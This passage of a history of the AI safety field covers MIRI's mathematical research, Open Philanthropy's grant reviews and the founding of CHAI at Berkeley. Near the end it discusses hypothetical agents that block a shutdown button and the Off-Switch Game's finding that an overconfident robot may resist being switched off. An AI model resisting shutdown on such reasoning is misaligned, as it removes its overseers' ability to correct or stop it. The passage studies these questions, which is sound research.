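Buck Shlegeris, one of the students Leike had thanked, replied that he gave Leech roughly a 30 per cent chance of being about right. He thought a larger discount was more likely to be correct, because alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue the goals people intend, "probably requires really focused attention". He thought people trying to do something else would probably not help much with some of its core problems. He guessed that the direct researchers were doing about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by its value. In the illustration, the 594 academics would then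 be worth about 47 direct researchers, a discount of 92 per cent.

Shlegeris also pointed out that Leech's claim that the two groups contributed similar amounts did not fit his own examples. Leech had listed nine kinds of useful academic work from about two decades, among them AIXI, inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand inputs designed to fool it. He had then named two products of the direct researchers in 2019 alone that seemed to him more significant than any of the nine.

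Leech answered that the nine were only the ones he had come across, and that if even he could think of nine, there were probably many more. He agreed that weighting them by value would be better than simply counting them, and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field's contributions that way. He thought it might also help to separate problems where indirect work is useful from those where it isn't, but he was already nervous about how many adjustable parts his model had. He suggested that their real disagreement might be about how well general AI research skills transfer to alignment, since he had been assuming they transfer fairly well.

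Other readers raised more specific problems. One wrote that working on a relevant topic without knowing about extinction risk might make the work 10 per cent less useful, or 98 per cent less, which in the illustration is the difference between 535 researchers and 12. Another objected to counting verification, because a proof needs an exact statement of what the system should do, and nobody knew how to write one for a requirement like not manipulating people, as they could for keeping a network's output below 1. A third compared the argument to saying that animal welfare gets plenty of attention because so many academics study animals. Leech later commented, "Overall I think the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound."

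Shlegeris has the stronger argument about results, since a list of nine examples is weak evidence compared with the two that Leech himself rated higher. But the transfer of skills matters more for the PhD pipeline. A student who had spent five years on safe reinforcement learning could have started work on advanced AI immediately, even if the thesis had solved none of that field's core problems. However, Leech's figures are for about 2020, when machine learning was much larger than in 2012, so they cannot show how many such students the institutes could have recruited earlier.

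Some academics were willing to work on AI safety once money was available. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and Leike reported in 2016 that most of it had gone to 37 projects around the world. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* noted that a number of the grantees were university researchers with no link to effective altruism, whose fields might help with safety. Leech had several times met academics who were interested in alignment but had not said so publicly, perhaps to protect their reputations. Krueger also remembered researchers who feared for their careers. Computer science departments probably had some potential supervisors who were hard to find.

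Finding them would not have been enough. In 2020, Shlegeris had the impression that most people doing safety research in universities had advisers without very good ideas about long-term alignment. That was after several years of growth, and the situation in 2012 is unlikely to have been better.

### Counting it all as safety

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh consider such work part of AI safety, not merely adjacent to it. They regard AI safety as a continuation of the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer, and they worry that defining it by extinction risk excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons. To survey the field, they searched two large databases of academic papers in November 2023 for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from the eleven influential works. They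 removed papers that did not focus on AI, did not state a clear need for safe AI or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

The largest group of these papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as how a system can learn to classify images when some labels are wrong. Others covered attacks on neural networks, agents that explore dangerously, and methods for seeing what a network is doing. If all this is safety research, then computer science departments had supervisors, students and jobs in safety, and only the part of the field concerned with extinction was short of them.

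Work on noise makes up a large share of the collection partly because the review searched for "robust", the usual word for a method that copes with noisy data. The review also left out online forums and most papers without peer review, and therefore missed much of what MIRI and its readers wrote. The annual number of papers grew from 2016, so the collection represents the years after the empirical turn better than the years before it.

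Even so, the review suggests which skills a safety institute could have found in a computer science department. A specialist in noisy labels knows how to train a network, corrupt its training data in a controlled way and measure the effect, and MIRI and FHI had hardly anyone who could do that. Such a specialist would have had little reason to think about agents that resist correction or rewrite their own goals. The review puts those problems in the smallest of its eight categories of risk, which also contains the papers that discuss extinction directly.

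## 2013 to 2017: MIRI's mathematics programme and its attempt at machine learning

In 2013 the Singularity Institute, newly renamed MIRI, began to focus mainly on research into agents that resist correction and agents that rewrite themselves. That October, Muehlhauser explained the move to full-time technical research in a conversation that MIRI (2014) later published as a transcript. He said that other organisations had taken over much of the old work on strategy and community-building, and that nobody else was going to make the technical progress. He also thought that technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did and drew more interest from academics.

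### From philosophy to mathematics

MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* uses the study of causes to illustrate why the institute thought mathematics should come before engineering. Philosophers argued for centuries about whether anyone could learn what causes what without running an experiment. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others worked out mathematics that sometimes makes this possible, and engineers then wrote software that infers causes from a data set in seconds. MIRI expected the parts of its own problem to pass through the same stages. It worried most about the step from philosophy to mathematics, because people turning an idea into mathematics can leave something out without noticing.

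Theory successfully came first in causal inference, but in AI the order has often been reversed. Yudkowsky himself said in the October conversation that researchers find an algorithm that works and only afterwards try to understand it. He took this as a reason to do the theory first, but it also meant that people who wanted to influence AI as it was being built would have to know the algorithms that worked.

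One of MIRI's first mathematical problems was the Löbian obstacle. It concerns an agent that will replace itself with a new version only if it can prove that everything the new version does will be safe. The new version acts when it has proved an action safe, using the same rules of proof, so the old version needs to know that anything provable under those rules is true. The logician Martin Löb showed that this can't be proved in general within a consistent set of rules. "If P is provable, then P is true" can be proved only for statements P that are themselves provable. The agent would therefore have to work out its successor's proofs in advance, which defeats the purpose of having a successor. It could instead approve a version with weaker rules, but that version could approve only a still weaker one, so the rules would weaken with each rewrite.

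Yudkowsky said the eventual theory of AI might avoid this obstacle altogether. He valued it as a way to get started, saying "It's crisp and mathy, and people can work on it," and those people would mostly be logicians.

### Workshops and a reading list

MIRI's reading guide for prospective researchers recommended textbooks on set theory, computability, probability, model theory and provability logic. Its author explained that the research was mainly mathematics, though many people expected software engineering or machine learning. MIRI sought solutions that assumed unlimited but finite computing power, hoping these would show which questions to ask. The shortest route to a job was to study the list, go to a few local MIRIx workshops, and then attend a MIRI workshop or two and show an ability to contribute. The author's own path to becoming a MIRI researcher had begun with an earlier version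 of the list.

The workshops did produce research. One in November 2012 led to a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own truth and so avoids some paradoxes of self-reference. Paul Christiano developed the system further, presented it at Harvard and began writing it up for a journal. The researchers later found that it was unsound, which showed that a small group could catch its own mathematical mistakes.

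By the autumn of 2016, MIRI employed seven technical researchers and was spending about $1.75 million a year, up from $950,000 in 2014. Since August 2015 it had run seven workshops and a seminar series and had sponsored a summer fellowship. In a public question session that October, MIRI (2016) compared its research fellows to full-time faculty and its assistant research fellows, on one- or two-year terms, to post-docs, but it named no equivalent to doctoral students. Newcomers were expected either to be at research level already or to reach it through the reading list and the workshops. According to the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, the ideal recruit could isolate parts of a difficult philosophical problem and express them mathematically.

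MIRI's choice of problems made it harder to find people who could guide a newcomer. In *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, the institute said that it favoured topics it believed were tractable, focused and uncrowded, and that could not be left to an early AI system to solve. Few people know an uncrowded topic well enough to supervise work on it. MIRI staff defended the policy by arguing that a nonprofit could do useful work that neither companies nor academic journals rewarded. If it had to satisfy journals anyway, one of them wrote, "we'd be better off based at a university". This is a good reason for a nonprofit to exist, but the policy left MIRI with few outsiders who could judge its research.

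### The October 2013 conversation

On 27 October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three sympathetic critics: Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who later co-founded Anthropic. Much of their discussion was about who could do the work.

Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for any team that Yudkowsky trained personally. He said it needed a large, decentralised community of brilliant academics and should "become a field like string theory". He wanted MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt and the AI researchers he knew, and less with whichever academics happened to pay attention. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best mix of skills for the job.

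Yudkowsky expected little from academics. In his experience, people who proposed ways to make AI safe almost never tried to break their own proposals, as anyone trained in computer security would. Steinhardt answered that his adviser yelled at him all the time for not criticising his ideas enough. Karnofsky said that people who engage casually with a subject often say stupid things until it gains some credibility, and then get much smarter about it. Amodei objected that nobody could judge academics by their work in a field that hardly existed. Yudkowsky said he had no good theory of why others made so little progress and was only reporting what he saw.

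Steinhardt's remark is the best argument in this exchange because it suggests that supervisors teach the habit of self-criticism. Yudkowsky half agreed, saying he would not be surprised if Benya Fallenstein, a mathematician who had been working on MIRI's problems for many weeks, picked up the skill through practice.

They also disagreed about how to give problems to outsiders. According to MIRI's (2014) summary of the discussion, Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain English description was enough, because academics learn to make problems precise themselves. Yudkowsky regarded people who could do this as miracles and thought MIRI had to solve 50 or 80 per cent of a problem before anyone else could take it on. If he was right, outside help could grow only as fast as MIRI's small staff could partly solve problems.

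The group tried this with a shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed a program that checks an input every thousand steps and halts when it reads a one. Yudkowsky found this uninteresting because it described the machine and not the reasoning of the agent running on it. An agent trying to build the tallest possible stack of blocks would put its hand in front of the button. He wanted an agent that pursued a goal and still had no reason to block the button. By the end, Steinhardt understood the problem but thought it depended on several smaller ones, and he said he would find one of those and solve it first. Yudkowsky agreed that he had arrived at the shutdown problem the same way. Getting that far took a long conversation, of a kind that a doctoral student could have with a supervisor every week.

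The transcript also shows how unfamiliar Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, was with machine learning. When Steinhardt said that people would want better ways to give AI systems complicated goals, Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt described programs that watch an expert drive a car and infer what the driver was trying to achieve. This is inverse reinforcement learning, on which Russell and Ng had published thirteen years earlier. "I have not heard of that as a reinforcement learning paradigm", Yudkowsky said. He immediately saw its weakness, that the programmers had already sorted the world into categories such as smooth and slippery road, and Steinhardt agreed that it came nowhere near solving the general problem. An expert might have made the same criticism, but would have known there was a literature to build on.

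Later Yudkowsky said that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt, then a Stanford student, told him they were the hottest thing around. Part of the disagreement was over wording. Yudkowsky meant the older enthusiasm for networks that nobody understood, and he thought newer ones were easier to inspect. Still, Steinhardt was right that deep learning was already taking over the field.

None of the visitors proposed that MIRI start running experiments. Karnofsky wanted to leave many of the hardest questions until researchers had more advanced AI to study, because he thought the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI". Muehlhauser didn't accept that MIRI was ignoring academia, and said academia was a large part of what he thought about at work. He thought their real disagreement might be about how much of the research to keep secret.

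Steinhardt spoke to Muehlhauser again in January 2014. According to notes from MIRI (2014), Steinhardt thought that cultural distance was perhaps a bigger obstacle to reaching other researchers than the difficulty of MIRI's arguments. He would have started the argument from badly engineered systems and the growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper with that framing, but some people were not excited about it. Nate Soares, who posted as So8res, succeeded Muehlhauser as director in 2015 and expected the biggest change to be "more engagement with the academic mainstream".

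### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Karnofsky, by then executive director of Open Philanthropy, and his colleagues were deciding how much money to give MIRI. They asked for its most noteworthy work of the previous eighteen months, and MIRI sent four papers and one result not yet written up. All five belonged to agent foundations, its mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The other was about systems that reason about themselves.

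Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, a machine learning researcher at Google. Two of them read each paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. MIRI presented the result it had not written up in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, who spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Finally, the advisers and staff met for a day.

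The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Internal and external reviewers found MIRI's progress "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive".

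They made an exception for a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which enabled theorem-proving software to reason about its own logic. Its outside reviewer considered it impressive and thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done it. The paper appeared at a conference on interactive theorem proving, so this time MIRI was working in an established field with its own specialists, but Open Philanthropy still had trouble finding a qualified reviewer. One of the other papers, by Vadim Kosoy, got very mixed reviews.

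Open Philanthropy summed up the advisers' view by comparing everything they had reviewed to one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it covers only five results. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff and, to prevent a conflict of interest, had avoided older work that might have involved Christiano. It also left out a paper MIRI had sent, which was written for an academic audience and accepted by a leading AI conference.

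The advisers considered the word "unsupervised" particularly important, and thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more in the same time. Open Philanthropy did not publish the advisers' reasons. Part of the explanation is probably, as Gleave says, that an experienced mentor can recognise an unpromising idea in minutes. A student without one may spend a year proving correct, difficult theorems that nobody needs, and "nontrivial, but unimpressive" is a fair description of such work. MIRI's researchers had colleagues who could check a proof, but hardly anyone outside the institute who could judge whether the result was worth proving.

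Amodei and Steinhardt had disagreed with MIRI about its whole approach three years earlier, and their opinion of whether agent foundations mattered was partly a continuation of that argument. The anonymous professors' opinions are better evidence of the work's quality, and most of the professors were not impressed either. Christiano had thought about these topics longest and tended to be the most optimistic of the four, which may mean that the work looks better to people who know it well, or just that people who like such problems spend longer on them.

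Soares had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. How far this excuses the bad reviews depends on how often good work would also disappoint reviewers. Suppose someone thinks the research is equally likely to be good or poor, and expects poor work to disappoint reviewers 95 per cent of the time. If good work would disappoint them 80 per cent of the time, bad reviews should lower the chance that the research is good only from 50 per cent to about 46. If good work would disappoint them 30 per cent of the time, the chance should fall to 24 per cent. Soares was in effect claiming that MIRI's situation was close to the first case. A commenter on MIRI's fundraising appeal doubted that any research could be so hard for experts to appreciate, especially as several people at Open Philanthropy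 had worked with MIRI before.

MIRI (2016) gave a conciliatory reply, in which Soares wrote that he either agreed with the criticisms or thought resolving them would take a longer conversation, and that he had held his predictions with low confidence. But he thought the reviewers had underrated two of the papers, because they had led directly to the unwritten result, logical induction. He conceded that if reviewers could not see that the papers were important steps, MIRI might have explained them badly.

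Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant had thought of on his walk to work, treats a probability as a price. For example, a ticket that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is a 7 should be worth about 10 cents to someone who has not computed the digit. If a reasoner kept pricing such tickets at 30 cents, a trader could sell them to it and make 20 cents each on average. Garrabrant and his colleagues showed how to set prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and the procedure is much too slow for practical use, but the result was a clear advance on a problem that MIRI had chosen years before.

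### A small grant and a larger one

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It still made a grant because it was unsure of its own assessment, wanted more people with more varied approaches working on the risks, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early and detailed description of the problem of giving machines the right values. But it thought MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of that problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. If so, MIRI had made potential supervisors scarcer, although Open Philanthropy gave no figures and the number lost would have been hard to count.

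The commenter who doubted Soares's prediction bet Carl Shulman $1,000, for charity, that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable, and lost. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $1.25 million a year for three years, about half its annual budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

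Open Philanthropy said that most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, and that it would not normally make such a grant based on one review. But this review strengthened the case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. The episode supports Soares's claim that some experts would see more in the work than the first reviewers had, but it also shows how much the grant depended on finding such an expert.

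### The machine learning agenda

Open Philanthropy was also concerned in 2016 that MIRI's staff had very little hands-on experience of machine learning. The one exception it named was Jessica Taylor, a recent hire. In May 2016 MIRI had announced a second research agenda, on machine learning, with Taylor in charge. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out eight areas of research on how to give a learning system the right objective and how to avoid bad side effects when the objective is slightly wrong.

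The first area in MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a post introducing the agenda, was how to train a system to notice when its training data do not settle a question. If every cat in a set of photographs is indoors and every dog outdoors, a program can sort them perfectly by looking at the background, but it will then label a dog on a sofa as a cat. A safer program would recognise that sorting by animal and sorting by background both fit the photographs, and ask a person which rule to use. This problem is easy to study by experiment, and a machine learning student could have started with a few thousand pictures.

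MIRI mostly meant to study such problems theoretically. Taylor said that one of her goals was to build theoretical tools for thinking about the rest of the alignment problem, and that machine learning systems were easy to think about because they were concrete. She contrasted trying to build a practical system with MIRI's usual question of how to achieve a good outcome given some powerful capability, such as extremely strong machine learning. She also argued that work suited to advanced AI arriving soon was more neglected, because there would be less safety research before it arrived. The new agenda moved MIRI closer to machine learning as a subject, but not yet to experiments.

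The agenda was also smaller than people later remembered. Leech's 2020 essay, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, puts about half of MIRI's research since 2016 under it, which matches the original plan. MIRI announced that half the team (Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend most of their time on it, and in its August strategy update MIRI (2016) still intended to split its time between the two agendas. But if three of the six research fellows spent, say, three-quarters of their time on it, that would come to a little over a third of the fellows' work. When Open Philanthropy investigated that year, MIRI had done very little of the work. Taylor also co-wrote the logical induction paper, which belonged to the older agenda, and the next two researchers due to join, Abram Demski and Mihály Bárász, were going to concentrate on agent foundations. MIRI hoped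 that the following couple of hires would be for machine learning.

Taylor, who led the agenda and was the one researcher whose machine learning experience Open Philanthropy had singled out, left MIRI in 2017. When a professor leaves a university group, older and former students may carry on the work, but MIRI had no students. Leech's estimate of half is therefore a fair description of what MIRI planned in 2016, but probably a large overestimate of what it did over the next four years.

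MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that senior staff had meanwhile decided that general AI was likely to arrive sooner than they had thought, citing the growing excitement and money in AI research among other signs. In its fundraiser later that year, MIRI (2017) said that it would continue with agent foundations but also explore new approaches and put more effort into testing ideas in working software. It now wanted exceptional software engineers, preferably with machine learning experience, and the next year it began paying people to retrain. Four years after Steinhardt had questioned its preference for mathematicians, MIRI was competing for people with the skills he had in mind against companies that could pay them far more.

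In February 2017, MIRI (2017) announced that Jan Leike, by then at DeepMind, had become a research adviser. It also invited applications for summer research internships at both MIRI and CHAI, the centre Stuart Russell had founded a few months earlier in Berkeley's computer science department.

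## From 2016: CHAI at Berkeley and doctoral scholarships at FHI

Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in August 2016 with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, roughly twice what the same funder gave MIRI in its first grant. Seven other professors joined him. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan taught computer science at Berkeley, Tom Griffiths taught psychology there, and the other four were computer scientists, two at Cornell and two at Michigan. All of them worked at universities that award doctorates, and most could supervise a thesis on machine learning. A student who worried about advanced AI could now say so when applying to a leading department and find professors interested in the subject. Apart from Hutter's group in Canberra, there had been almost nowhere to do this.

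### Why the funder wanted a centre

Open Philanthropy expected the centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about and discuss AI safety, so that more of them would choose it as a career, and to let those who already had spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety an accepted part of machine learning. MIRI had been unable to do this and, in Open Philanthropy's view, had sometimes made matters worse. Russell's reputation was a great help. He had co-written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the most widely used AI textbooks, and Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it cared about.

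Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year with full funding, and eventually about $7 million a year. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American defence research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of this money was already committed or soon would be, and he did not plan to announce a centre without much more funding. He had also applied for a National Science Foundation grant of $7 million to $10 million over ten years. These grants are very competitive, and the decision was still months away, so Open Philanthropy did not wait for it.

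Open Philanthropy believed that long-term support would help Russell recruit. The grant's five-year length was especially important for recruiting doctoral students, who need most of that time to finish. MIRI's first grant lasted only one year, so even if MIRI had been able to award degrees, it could not responsibly have promised a student a doctorate on that funding.

### Do new centres build fields?

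Open Philanthropy also cited its unfinished historical research, which suggested that new academic centres were "a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts to build new fields". Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, was doing this research. Eight months after the grant, he published his conclusions in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017). He found that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and centres, and that these often worked.

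Muehlhauser studied bioethics most closely. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a bioethics institute at Georgetown University, which within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early staff wrote two of the most influential documents in the field. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 per cent required one by 1984. Muehlhauser estimated that funders had spent only $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

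This is encouraging for CHAI, but bioethics had an unusual advantage. American doctors had largely abandoned medical ethics as a subject, so when courts and government commissions needed experts, the bioethicists had few rivals. Machine learning in 2016 had many capable researchers with their own ideas about which problems mattered.

Law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, is a closer comparison because its supporters had to win over established law schools. Henry Manne founded the first law-school centre for the subject at Miami. He taught economics to law professors in several-week seminars and ran fellowships for economics students to take law degrees. Of his 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts. In the 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began paying for programmes at elite law schools, and once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure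 to keep up. From 1985 to 1989, Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on this, or more than $9 million in 2017 prices. Manne's fellowships are the closest match in these histories to what AI safety lacked, because they helped people trained in one discipline take a degree in another.

In American geriatrics, the John A. Hartford Foundation paid for new centres and for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Muehlhauser thought many of its projects had worked well and some had disappointed. But the foundation had made $451 million in grants by 2012, about eighty times CHAI's launch grant, so its success is weak evidence of what one small centre can do. American environmentalism, by contrast, grew quickly with much less central planning by large donors.

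These histories support Open Philanthropy's claim about how often successful efforts to build a field included centres, but a funder deciding whether to pay for a centre needs to know how often centres succeed. If 90 per cent of successful efforts included a centre and 90 per cent of failed efforts did too, the centres made no visible difference. If only 30 per cent of failed efforts did, a centre would be a good sign, though perhaps only because promising fields attract centres. Muehlhauser could not distinguish these possibilities with his method, since he chose cases partly because good histories of them existed, and people write more histories of fields that grew. He also described his conclusions as rough impressions, except those on bioethics, and he was working for Open Philanthropy, which had already made the grant.

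Muehlhauser did examine two fields that grew slowly, cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them) and molecular nanotechnology (a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines). In both, early supporters sought popular attention before doing much technical work, and they spoke dismissively of the neighbouring sciences. Cryobiologists and chemists responded by keeping them out. Muehlhauser was very unsure how much this had mattered, since both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. Still, the description fits parts of MIRI's early history uncomfortably well, and it is a better argument for CHAI than the success stories, because a professor who had written the standard AI textbook was much harder to keep out.

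### The forecast and the later grants

With the launch grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50 per cent chance that in two years the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field, in the view of at least one of the funder's technical advisers. The funder must therefore have been fairly confident of each condition. If the two were independent, for example, a 70 per cent chance of each would give about a 50 per cent chance of both.

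Open Philanthropy did not report the outcome when it announced its later grants, and it can't be determined from the known sums. The launch grant supplied $1.1 million in the second year if Berkeley spent it evenly. The Leverhulme money would have added about $150,000 and a supplementary grant from July 2017 at most about $404,000, for a total of up to about $1.7 million. CHAI also had other donors, so it may have reached $2 million. The condition about reputation was probably met, because Open Philanthropy kept funding the centre and in 2021 more than doubled the size of its main grant.

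| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launching CHAI |
| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | Contractors and part-time staff |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 over two years | One year of machine learning researchers, two years of other support |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 over two years | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
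| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 over five years | Research and student training |

These six grants come to about $19.1 million. BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, is a nonprofit outside the university that hires people to help university research groups. In 2017 Open Philanthropy mentioned that BERI had given CHAI web development and help with events, and might later hire engineers or illustrators. By January 2019 engineers had become the main purpose of the funding, after Open Philanthropy talked to professors and students and concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. The later $705,000 grant also paid for machine learning researchers hired by BERI. Open Philanthropy then gave BERI another $1,126,160, mostly to build and run a computing cluster for CHAI.

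The funder did not say why a nonprofit should do the hiring, but it could probably hire people faster and for shorter periods than a state university. The grants also show that doctoral students were not enough for experimental work, even in one of the world's best computer science departments. A student can spend months making a training system run reliably before learning anything from it, and an experienced engineer can take over much of that work. Cody Wild, one of CHAI's research engineers, co-authored the paper on its best-known early experiment on deep learning.

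### Counting the students

CHAI had roughly 25 PhD students in September 2020, along with nine faculty investigators and 18 affiliated professors, according to *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020). *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) gives the same figure in a paragraph copied from the earlier report, so it is not a new count. A record six new PhD students joined in autumn 2020 to study with Russell and Dragan. The centre added eight graduate students in the eighteen months to December 2021, probably including those six, and two more in the year to spring 2023.

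These reports and Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) name eleven people who had finished PhDs by spring 2023. Four became professors: Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford, Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton, Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Andrea Bajcsy at Carnegie Mellon. Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis went to DeepMind, and Thanard Kurutach to the self-driving car company Cruise. Adam Gleave went to FAR.AI, the nonprofit he had founded. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Vael Gates and Paria Rashidinejad took postdoctoral posts.

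The 2022 report's total is one higher because it includes six PhDs from a period when only five of these people finished. The sixth seems to be Karthika Mohan, who left for a professorship at Oregon State, but CHAI (2021) described her as a postdoctoral scholar. Not all eleven were trained in computing. Gates's PhD was in neuroscience, and Gilbert's was in machine ethics and epistemology.

Four professors out of eleven is a high rate, since Roy and colleagues estimate that about one engineering PhD in eight can expect such a post. But the comparison makes CHAI look better than it should, because Berkeley's graduates do well in the academic job market anyway, and Russell's 2020 list included only former students whom the centre thought likely to make substantial contributions. His reports also have a gap in early 2022, so there may have been other graduates with less impressive jobs. Still,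 four professors can train students of their own. Russell believed that Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired after a job talk about the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

CHAI's first graduates were largely students whom Berkeley had admitted for reasons other than AI safety. Sadigh belonged to Shankar Sastry's laboratory, also at Berkeley, and came to CHAI through a collaboration with Dragan. Fisac became interested through a course on human-compatible AI that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016, before the centre opened. Shah had been studying the theory of programming languages and switched to safety in autumn 2017. These students came through the general machine learning pipeline, or in Shah's case from another part of computer science, once there were professors nearby who cared about safety.

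This explains how CHAI could produce results so quickly, since a student who came because of the centre in 2017 was unlikely to finish before 2022. It also makes the centre's contribution harder to measure, because some of these students might have worked with Russell or Dragan anyway. CHAI counted 33 of the 44 papers Sadigh wrote after July 2016 as directly related to its goals, and 12 of Fisac's 21. So their interest lasted, even if CHAI was generous in what it counted.

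Later students could choose Berkeley for its work on safety. Several CHAI professors sat on the admissions committee of the university's AI laboratory, and the committee noticed more and more applicants mentioning CHAI. This may have mattered as much as the funding, because applicants who wanted to work on safety no longer had to find one sympathetic professor and hope the others would agree.

Once admitted, students had an adviser, two weekly seminars (one technical and one interdisciplinary), and courses on subjects such as the control of artificial general intelligence. They also mentored interns. The students thought the informal parts of the training were more important, especially helping one another and talking to other members of the AI laboratory, where CHAI had its offices. CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it was online. Just over half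 of the 2020 participants said it had led them to change their work significantly, though many already cared about the subject, since CHAI chose them on the recommendation of earlier participants.

### What they first produced

CHAI's first papers were mostly theory. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, turned the problem that Russell and Ng had described in 2000 into a game that a person and a robot play together. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what is valuable, so both do better if the person teaches and the robot learns.

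Suppose a woman values a cup of coffee at 4 and a cup of tea at 3, but the coffee is at the back of a cupboard and the effort of fetching it takes 2 off its value. On her own she makes tea, because 3 is more than 4 − 2. Now suppose a robot is watching and will bring her the same drink, without any effort from her, on the next five mornings. If she makes tea, she gets 3 + (5 × 3), or 18. If she makes coffee, she gets 2 + (5 × 4), or 22. So she makes coffee, which is worse for her that morning, to show the robot what she likes. A robot that assumed she was choosing only for that morning might overestimate how much she liked coffee.

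Hadfield-Menell and his three co-authors then applied this idea to the problem that had occupied Yudkowsky and Steinhardt in 2013, of how to build an agent that lets people switch it off. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the first version of *The Off-Switch Game* to 24 November 2016. Imagine a robot considering an action that will be worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The owner knows which it is, but the robot does not. It has these options:

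- Act immediately: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −10) = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait, and let the owner either allow the action or switch the robot off: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

Waiting is best, because the owner will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad. Unlike Yudkowsky's block-stacking agent, this robot is unsure what its owner wants, and it can learn about that from the owner's decision to press the switch. It therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to value obedience.

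The conclusion weakens if the owner makes mistakes. Suppose she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below 0.4. In this version of the game, the robot prefers waiting only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the action is to be harmful. A very confident robot will therefore defer only to a very reliable owner. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good and the owner is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it goes ahead, because acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4.

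That would be reasonable if the robot's confidence were justified. But as Russell acknowledged, a robot that starts with bad assumptions may wrongly conclude that it knows exactly what people want, and then it can still resist being switched off. This is a serious limitation, because a robot with wrong beliefs about human wishes is the one people would most need to stop. CHAI claimed only to have "taken a bite out of" the problem, and thought the paper had also made it easier to discuss by showing which assumptions the answer depended on. The second claim seems fair, since someone who disagreed could now point to the assumption they thought was wrong, which had been difficult in the 2013 conversation.

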